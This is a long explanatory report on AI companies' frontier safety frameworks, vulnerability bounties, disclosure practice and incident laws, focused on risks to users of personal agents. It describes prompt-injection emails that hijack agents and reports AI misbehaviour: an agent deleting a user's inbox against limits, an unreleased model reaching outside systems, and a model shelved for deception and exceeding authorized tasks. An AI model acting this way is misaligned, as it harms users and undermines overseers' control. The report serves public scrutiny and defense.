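The company names a potential model ability that could cause enormous harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold at which that ability becomes dangerous and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

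Testing is the hardest part, because a model that can do a dangerous task may still fail it if the testers don't get the best out of the model. Anthropic (2026) has admitted that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

A company may therefore have to act before it is certain. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

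### What the frameworks cover

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, according to the company's policy page, which was updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Meta replaced its earlier policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April. The newest edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February.

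| Company | Version | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, models that pursue the wrong goals |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that pursue the wrong goals |
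| Meta | 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among others |

xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, put its own framework into effect on June 30. It covers "significant risks" from developing and releasing those models, and concedes that nobody can easily foresee every way the public might use them.

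OpenAI also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. According to OpenAI (2026), it shows how the company's practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers, while the older one remains the basis for OpenAI's internal decisions.

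### Thieves and insiders

All of these policies treat theft of a model's weights as a serious danger. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. In 2024, Anthropic described planned protections that included temporary access to the weights, approval by more than one person, and fake weights that would reveal an intruder who tried to take them.

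Employees are a harder problem because some of them need access. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the level of protection it was then preparing for more dangerous models. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the standard was meant to stop, and it now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, though it still had controls against insiders.

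Google has since raised its requirements. Frontier Risk's newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that Google now applies a standard it calls Security Level 2+ to the risk of misuse. The standard adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups to the second of five security levels proposed by the research organization RAND.

These measures do little to protect the owner of a personal agent. Someone who stole the model behind Dots would not also get users' mailboxes or saved logins. For users, an employee who can read private messages is a greater worry than one who could steal the weights, and a company could guard its weights perfectly while still giving too many staff access to customers' data.

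### Outside review and exceptions

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, which is better than letting the company choose them alone.

Google's commitment is looser. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Frontier Risk thinks the April update improved the policy overall, but calls its new governance section thin and concludes that Google still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

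At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide and can overrule the group. A board committee oversees the process. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A company that decides for itself which safeguards are "sufficient" can fairly easily meet a requirement to have them.

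The advisory process depends on having people to do the assessments, and in August there was a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a team for this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI said the team still existed.

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* notes that OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The argument for this exception is that one company's restraint achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. But the exception also lets the least careful competitor affect how careful OpenAI has to be. Anthropic's policy also addresses competitors, in an appendix.

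### When a company breaks its own policy

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and publicly reported four areas where it had failed to comply. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. It also admitted to weak testing methods and to tests that were not designed to provide the safety margin it had promised.

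Anthropic concluded that none of this had posed more than a minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying that this would prevent rushed work. That may well be right, since three days made little difference. But Anthropic wrote the rule, discovered that it had broken it, judged the consequences and relaxed it, all without any outsider having a say.

Anthropic's employees can report suspected violations, and the company has a policy against retaliation. In February 2026 it expanded the reporting channels and added an informal way to ask about a possible violation. Internal reporting is useful because outsiders would rarely know that a company had skipped a test.

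California law has made the promises somewhat more binding. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small amount for these companies, but a lawsuit could also force them to produce internal documents. A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less in each new version of its framework.

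### The everyday risk to a user

The frameworks focus on large-scale disasters, and none sets a threshold for how easily a stranger can turn a personal agent against its user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's newer governance document sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

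If the thief in the electricity-bill example sent the same email to a million people who use agents and 1% of them paid the $140, 10,000 victims would lose a total of $1.4 million. That would be a serious crime, but the loss would be about 0.14% of $1 billion.

The cybersecurity thresholds do not fill this gap. They concern how well a model could attack other people's systems, whereas prompt injection makes an agent misuse access that its user has already given it. A model that is bad at finding software flaws could still be tricked into forwarding a password-reset email to a stranger.

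The parts of the frameworks about loss of control are more relevant, because an agent that ignores its user's limits, as Summer Yue's did, may have a milder form of the same problem. But the companies are looking for far worse behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers how a model might secretly work against the company, and concludes that catastrophic harm of this kind is more likely to come from use of its models inside Anthropic than from customers' use. That is a sensible priority for preventing a disaster, but it provides little information about how safely an agent will handle a customer's email.

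Companies mostly leave everyday risks to product security. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), one group at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while Google reviews application launches separately. Microsoft divides responsibility in a similar way. An earlier edition of its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), placed a broader set of risks under the company's general AI governance program.

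Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also describes more testing and monitoring of agents. The count does not measure how often a review stopped a product or how hard the reviewers tried to trick an agent.

There is a good case for keeping the two systems separate. People who assess biological weapons are not necessarily good at designing an approval button, and a single policy covering both could become too vague to enforce. But the public gets far more detail about frontier frameworks, which usually have named thresholds and dated versions. Buyers of a personal agent would benefit from something similar for prompt injection, with a specified test, a maximum attack success rate and a commitment to delay the product if it fails the test.

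Anthropic has already published a similar goal for its biological weapons filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a promise to build an internal system that could get around those filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two using bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. It could set the same sort of target for emails that try to hijack an agent.

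### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI's framework had an important test on August 7, 2026, when the company announced after several days of evaluations that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

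The restrictions delayed training and required more computing power. On August 18 OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by practicing tasks and receiving rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that new monitoring increased the computing power OpenAI needed by about 20%.

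On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, and it released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra.

This is fairly good evidence that the framework influenced what OpenAI did. The company had written down the consequence more than a year earlier, and it accepted the disadvantages when the situation arose. It also acted on a suspicion when it could have waited for proof. The timing gives some reason for doubt, because OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework while still deciding how the old version applied to Astra. A rewrite could make the rules stricter, and the problems OpenAI had found were a good reason for one. But the framework binds OpenAI less tightly than it appears to if the company can change a rule just as it becomes burdensome.

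OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

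OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that its published framework binds the company, even though canceling a planned release is a bigger step than delaying one. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but the reported problem was this model's behavior. OpenAI seems to have applied an internal standard, and outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short of it.

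Even so, the decision matters more to users of personal agents than most decisions under the framework, because it concerned deception and overstepping instructions. Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, so people were connecting their email to agents run by a model that, by OpenAI's own assessment, had Critical hacking abilities. The framework required safeguards against people using those abilities for attacks. Preventing a planted email from redirecting a dot was left to the product's own protections.

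OpenAI has begun to put more of its standards in writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

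### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic originally made a stronger promise than most of its competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

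Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped this general promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) said that the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Under the new policy, Anthropic separates its recommendations for the whole industry from what it will do alone, publishes safety goals, and regularly reports on the risks of its models. In April it clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it, as any company can.

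On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of the policy's most important thresholds, which is for AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

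Anthropic made the announcement to investors in a prospectus, which a company files before selling shares. American securities law penalizes false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a stronger legal reason to be accurate there than in a voluntary policy.

Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no particular incident had led to the delay and that smaller research projects would continue. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up.

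Amodei described the measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and as first steps toward rules he wants governments to adopt. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. But he thinks companies need to slow down at the most dangerous stage. He also argues that good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them, which puts pressure on competitors.

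The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to postpone training in November, but it hardly shows that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* could have forced them to. They could have begun training on schedule without breaking a published promise to wait six weeks, and they can resume when they choose.

The next version may be easier to enforce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy on the speed of its research. If the policy includes a specific condition for slowing down, outsiders will be able to check whether Anthropic does so when the condition is met. Outside evaluators now work inside the company, an arrangement the White House Accord also encourages, and they may be better able to check than people who have only the published documents.

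### The AI Agent Index

Buyers can use independent ratings instead of reading all these policies, but each rating measures something different. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to personal agents because it covers finished products. It records what developers had published about the design, abilities and safety of 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, agents that operate a web browser, and tools for office work. The researchers also asked the companies for corrections.

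No published results from the developer's own safety tests were found for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders was found for 23. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that could do the most without human help.

A long safety report on the model inside an agent does not fill this gap, because the agent's tools and permissions also affect how well it resists attacks.

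The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, before Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots. It also records whether a company published test results, regardless of how well the agent did. An agent that failed half its attack tests would therefore get more credit for disclosure than a safer agent with unpublished results.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades whole companies. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Companies could provide more evidence by answering a survey. Eight independent experts then graded the companies from A to F.

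| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

The institute did not grade Microsoft. No company received better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people.

These grades are a year old, and every company in the table except OpenAI has since replaced or revised its framework. The experts also had to combine very different things into one letter. Prompt injection against a personal agent is a tiny part of what the index considers, so a company could earn a good grade for its governance and research while selling an agent with unsafe default settings. The institute thinks that companies are racing toward dangerous systems, and someone who considers those dangers remote would probably choose different indicators.

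### How disclosure affects a rating

Both indexes depend heavily on what companies publish, partly because researchers have few other ways to compare companies. This gives companies a useful incentive to disclose more. For example, Anthropic's list of failures to comply with its own policy gives experts something to assess and probably helps its reputation for transparency. But a journalist looking for broken promises will find four at Anthropic, and may find none at a company that never checked its own compliance.

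The dots' results are a similar case. OpenAI's figure for how often dots exceeded their instructions would count in its favor in an index of disclosure. In a comparison of how agents behave, the same figure makes OpenAI look worse than Meta, which has no equivalent figure for Muse, although Meta's agent could be better or much worse. If OpenAI's next figure were higher, its marketing staff would have an obvious reason to omit it.

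A rating could address this by scoring openness and performance separately, and by marking missing test results as unknown rather than assuming they are average. Better still, the raters could buy the products and attack them under the same conditions. That would cost more than reading company documents, and the raters would have to repeat the tests whenever a company changed its model, but a company could no longer improve its rating by withholding test results.

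## How companies receive and disclose vulnerabilities

Companies decide which of their own test results to publish, but have less control over what outsiders find. A researcher who discovers a flaw can tell the company, make it public, sell the details to criminals or do nothing. With disclosure policies, companies aim to make telling them the most attractive choice.

Most developers ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes only once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The researcher first sends a report, ideally with steps that reproduce the problem. The company then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. Engineers write and test a fix, which the company releases on a date agreed with the researcher, along with an advisory that credits the researcher.

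Researchers and companies first keep a flaw secret to keep it from attackers while users have no protection. They publish it later to tell users why they need to update. Publication has a deadline because a company that faced no publicity could leave a report unanswered for years.

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. It keeps them confidential, asks the researcher to do the same, and gives credit on request, but it sets no time limit for a fix. Under its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI aimed to give researchers permission to publish within 90 days of a report. They had to stay silent until they received permission, even if OpenAI missed that target.

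The same terms offered safe harbor, a promise to treat research as authorized if it follows the rules. Breaking into a computer without authorization is a crime in many countries, even when the intruder means to help. Researchers could use only their own accounts. If they reached somebody else's data, they had to stop, report it immediately and delete their copies.

OpenAI can authorize attacks only on its own systems. A dot can connect to thousands of apps that other companies run, and OpenAI requires anyone testing certain connections between agents and outside tools to obey those companies' terms as well. A researcher may therefore have to read several sets of rules before testing whether a planted message can hijack a dot.

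### Why hosted products have few CVEs

OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products. It generally issues them for flaws in software that people install, but generally not for flaws on its servers. It also doesn't issue them for misconfigurations, jailbreaks or anything found through its normal internal security work.

Leaving server-side flaws out of the public catalogue is practical, because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs a server, but it badly distorts comparisons. If OpenClaw and Dots each had 100 flaws that let strangers command the agent, the catalogue could list 100 for OpenClaw and none for Dots.

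Customers also have reason to care about a server flaw after it is fixed, because someone may have used it to read their email. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of serious server flaws and how long each took to fix, without explaining how the flaws worked. Buyers could then compare OpenAI with OpenClaw on more nearly equal terms. In November, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which researchers from the company Cathedral would attack OpenAI's defenses. Under the current policy, the public may never see a CVE for the flaws they find on OpenAI's servers.

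### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI has several bug bounty programs, and their maximum rewards differ widely.

| What the researcher finds | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A critical security flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or Codex | $30,000 |
| An exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| A way to hijack an agent, or another serious safety problem | $7,500 |
| A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biology safeguards test | $50,000 |

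The first two figures come from *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The third comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* and dates from that program's launch in March 2026. The fourth is the reward in a private program; OpenAI doubled that reward from $25,000.

Most researchers earn far less than these amounts. In the spring of 2026, DIGIT reported that OpenAI's security program had rewarded 417 bugs, with a recent average payment of $590.95. OpenAI had raised its maximum payment from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*.

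OpenAI's November 2026 changes to its rewards probably matter more to most researchers than the maximum payout. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and OpenAI now pays extra for a reliable demonstration of the flaw. It also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing new features. The campaigns could be useful for Dots, which gained payments and website sign-ins within ten weeks of launch.

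Total bounty spending is a poor way to compare companies, because a company can pay generously and still exclude the attacks that most worry its customers. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid $17 million in bounties in 2025 and that Microsoft had extended its program to third-party code. Microsoft's change is sensible, given how many break-ins start in such code. But customers can't tell from either fact whether the company would pay for, or even accept, a report that a planted email had hijacked its assistant. Buyers should ask Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta separately whether they would.

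### When a hijacked agent counts as a flaw

OpenAI's 2024 terms excluded most problems with a model's behavior on the grounds that they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That was a fair description of prompt injection, but the exclusion left researchers with little reward for studying it.

OpenAI (2026) partly changed course in March with its safety bounty, which accepts some serious risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. One is third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. Another is a harmful action by an agent where the damage is plausible and material, even if the researcher does not show that an attacker caused it. The program covers ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", which should include Dots, but still excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

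| | OpenAI | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | Bugcrowd, a bounty website, or an encrypted report to the company | Privately through GitHub |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Legal protection | Safe harbor for testing within the rules | Less necessary, because researchers can attack their own copies |
| Publication | CVEs mainly for software that users install | Advisories for the flaws it accepts |
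| Prompt injection | Counts if it causes harm and works at least half the time | Counts if it gets past a security boundary |
| Harmful action with no attacker | Counts if the harm is plausible and material | Generally not a vulnerability |

If a dot deleted someone's inbox, as Summer Yue's agent did, that person could report it under OpenAI's program. OpenClaw would probably treat the same deletion as an ordinary bug, because the agent had permission to delete email and crossed no boundary.

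OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least 50% of the time is harder to justify from a victim's point of view. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time would not qualify, but an attacker who tried it three times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

OpenAI's rule makes triage easier. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and can run it again to check the fix. Confirming an attack that works 1% of the time could take hundreds of runs. OpenAI could keep the rule for quick reports and also accept attacks that succeed less often from researchers who supply records of several hundred attempts.

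OpenAI also offers more for conventional flaws. A researcher who gets into a ChatGPT user's mailbox through a critical mistake in the code can earn up to $30,000, four times the maximum in March for getting in with a planted email, although the victim loses the same messages either way. OpenAI sometimes moves reports between the two programs, so the difference won't always apply, but a researcher choosing what to study will probably notice it.

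### Too many reports

Bounties work only if the company can read what arrives. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described the flood of worthless reports that ended the project's bounty in January 2026 as "death by a thousand slops", according to OpenClaw. ("Slop" is a common insult for careless AI output.)

An AI tool can write a convincing but false vulnerability report in seconds, and a maintainer may need an hour to establish that it is wrong. At an hour each, the 12 reports OpenClaw received on an average day would keep one and a half people busy full-time. Ending payments for reports removes one motive for sending false ones, but it cannot solve the problem alone, since OpenClaw received that many reports without ever paying for them.

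Steinberger wants to change what earns researchers respect. An advisory used to be an event for which a project stopped everything, he writes, and that process breaks down when several arrive each day. He would rather get a rough report with a real demonstration than a polished one without, and he thinks someone who finds and fixes a flaw deserves more credit than someone who files "the scariest GHSA title". (GHSA is the prefix on GitHub's advisory numbers.)

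Rewarding fixes would discourage people from sending reports they don't understand, because they would struggle to write a fix, especially if the flaw doesn't exist. But some good researchers don't know a project well enough to change it safely, and an incomplete fix can give users false confidence. Rewarding fixes also works only for open code, since nobody outside OpenAI, for example, can write a fix for its servers. Projects could instead give full credit for a demonstrated flaw and extra credit for a fix that passes review.

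### Rules that filter reports

A written statement of what the software protects is one of the best filters for AI-written vulnerability reports. Trail of Bits divides handling these reports into removing duplicates, rejecting false alarms and correcting severity. Simple tools handle duplicates well, according to its *Introducing Patch the Planet*. The other two tasks require knowledge of the project, and models rate everything as critical without guidance. This probably helps explain why OpenClaw rejected so many reports labelled critical. Trail of Bits found one cryptography project's security documentation "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms.

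One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits found that other AI-written reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about what the project was trying to protect. This supports Steinberger's case for SECURITY.md.

The case against strict rules is that their writers can be wrong about what is safe. For example, OpenClaw's developers once considered access by Telegram username a feature. If SECURITY.md had listed it as expected behavior, a maintainer could have closed an accurate report in good faith. The danger may grow as researchers give these files to their AI tools, because a tool that follows a bad rule will discard the finding before any person sees it.

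OpenAI's safety bounty reduces the harm done by a narrow definition of "vulnerability" because it lets researchers report real risks that the security team would have to reject. OpenClaw could do something similar without paying anyone by keeping a public list of accepted risks and reviewing the list whenever several people report the same risk.

### Patch the Planet

AI companies also find flaws in software that other people maintain. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report before it goes out, and OpenAI normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent. OpenAI makes exceptions if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the maintainer does not respond or act. The policy sets no strict publication deadline, which helps volunteer maintainers who need time, but users may stay unaware of a serious flaw for longer.

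On June 22, 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, which sends maintainers proposed fixes along with vulnerability reports. In the first week, their engineers worked on 19 projects. They publicly submitted 64 sets of code changes, 37 of which maintainers had accepted, and filed 51 issues, 19 of which already had a fix. Curl, which had closed its bug bounty five months earlier, was among the first participants.

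These totals can't be used as a count of vulnerabilities because many reports were still private, which makes the public figures too low, and some of the 64 submissions were new tests, tools or features. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been security fixes.

Each project begins with a conversation about where help would be useful. Trail of Bits' engineers then spare maintainers the triage by reproducing every finding, checking it against the project's own documents and correcting its severity rating before passing it on. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), maintainers still decide which fixes to accept and how to disclose the flaws. The developers of aiohttp, a library for web connections, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report.

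Other projects have taken longer. Trail of Bits' later figures, from the autumn, cover 72 codebases:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the maintainers | 472 | 23% |
| Fix submitted but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| No fix yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Two-thirds of the reported issues still had no fix, even though this program had paid experts and strong models and explicitly aimed to write fixes. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but checking and fixing them still takes skilled people. The public should therefore judge programs like this by how many fixes reach users, since a large number of discoveries can mean that many people are still unprotected.

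### The PHP flaws

The program's biggest public test involved PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. In August, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on a site. OpenAI's October post *Patch the Planet* reports that Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one.

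OpenAI and its partners kept the details private for two months. OpenAI then proposed a five-stage process based on the experience, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that can protect many users, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
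3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators.
5. Maintainers release the fix, and the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

How early an organization is told about a vulnerability would depend on whom it protects, how long it needs to respond and whether it can keep the information secret. If OpenClaw had a flaw this serious, a company that hosts thousands of agents might hear weeks before someone running one at home. That is reasonable if the company uses the time to protect its customers. But each extra organization told early makes it more likely that the flaw will leak before the home user hears about it.

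Krazit (2026) judges in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the disclosure process nearly worked for PHP but broke down at the end. Companies around the world rushed to install the fixes on October 21, and many sites had already gone offline as a precaution.

Keeping a flaw private does not stop others from finding it, as Wiz's independent discovery shows. If two teams could find the same flaw within a few months, a criminal with a similar model might have found it too. OpenAI expects many more findings like these and has asked maintainers and researchers how long flaws should stay private. Two months may be too long for flaws that widely available models can find in an afternoon.

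### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed much less about a potentially larger problem. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

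They had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The usual sequence of private report, fix and publication does not fit this kind of flaw well, because no single maintainer can repair the mathematics. Every organization that uses an affected algorithm has to replace it, which can take years, and a detailed publication would help attackers throughout that time.

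Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described successful attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication put few people at risk. Publication also let outsiders check the work. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a researcher with an attack like the one on HAWK can hand over the code, and anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys. Outsiders cannot check the December findings this way.

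The one useful thing a maintainer can learn from the December statement is to move to the post-quantum standards soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That is more convincing than the reassurance because it costs them money. But someone who maintains a personal agent cannot tell from this whether to start with the connections that carry users' passwords or with the signatures that prove an update is genuine.

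The public learned even less, partly because the official warnings seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two American notices from December 2. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the same agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if an attack is difficult today but likely to become easier, though neither notice made that clear. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the conflicting messages unsettled markets for a week.

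Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason to withhold the methods. The case for withholding the names is weaker, because organizations need them to decide what to replace first, but a skilled attacker with a strong model might be able to work out where to look from a name alone. The companies warn that other laboratories could make similar discoveries, so the information may not stay secret. They have not said when or under what conditions they will publish the rest.

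## What companies report after an incident

Keeping a flaw secret may protect customers who cannot fix it yet, but after a break-in, the people affected need to know what happened to their data, and everyone else needs to know whether it could happen again. Companies still decide most of what becomes public, because the laws on reporting AI incidents cover few events and keep the reports confidential.

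### What companies must report

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, covers incidents as well as safety frameworks. The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
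- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

An incident in which a personal agent emptied ten thousand mailboxes would probably fit none of these. Even if it did, this law would not require OpenClaw's developers to report it, because they do not train the models their software uses.

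New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In Europe, the AI Act requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice sets deadlines.

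| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Applies to companies that sign |
| What counts | The four kinds above | Broadly similar safety incidents | Serious cybersecurity breaches, disrupted infrastructure, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
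| Who is told | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| What becomes public | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 | Annual reports from a new state office | Nothing automatically |

California accepts incident reports from developers and the public through a confidential website, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the yearly summaries will combine incidents without naming developers, so customers will not be able to use them to compare OpenAI with Google.

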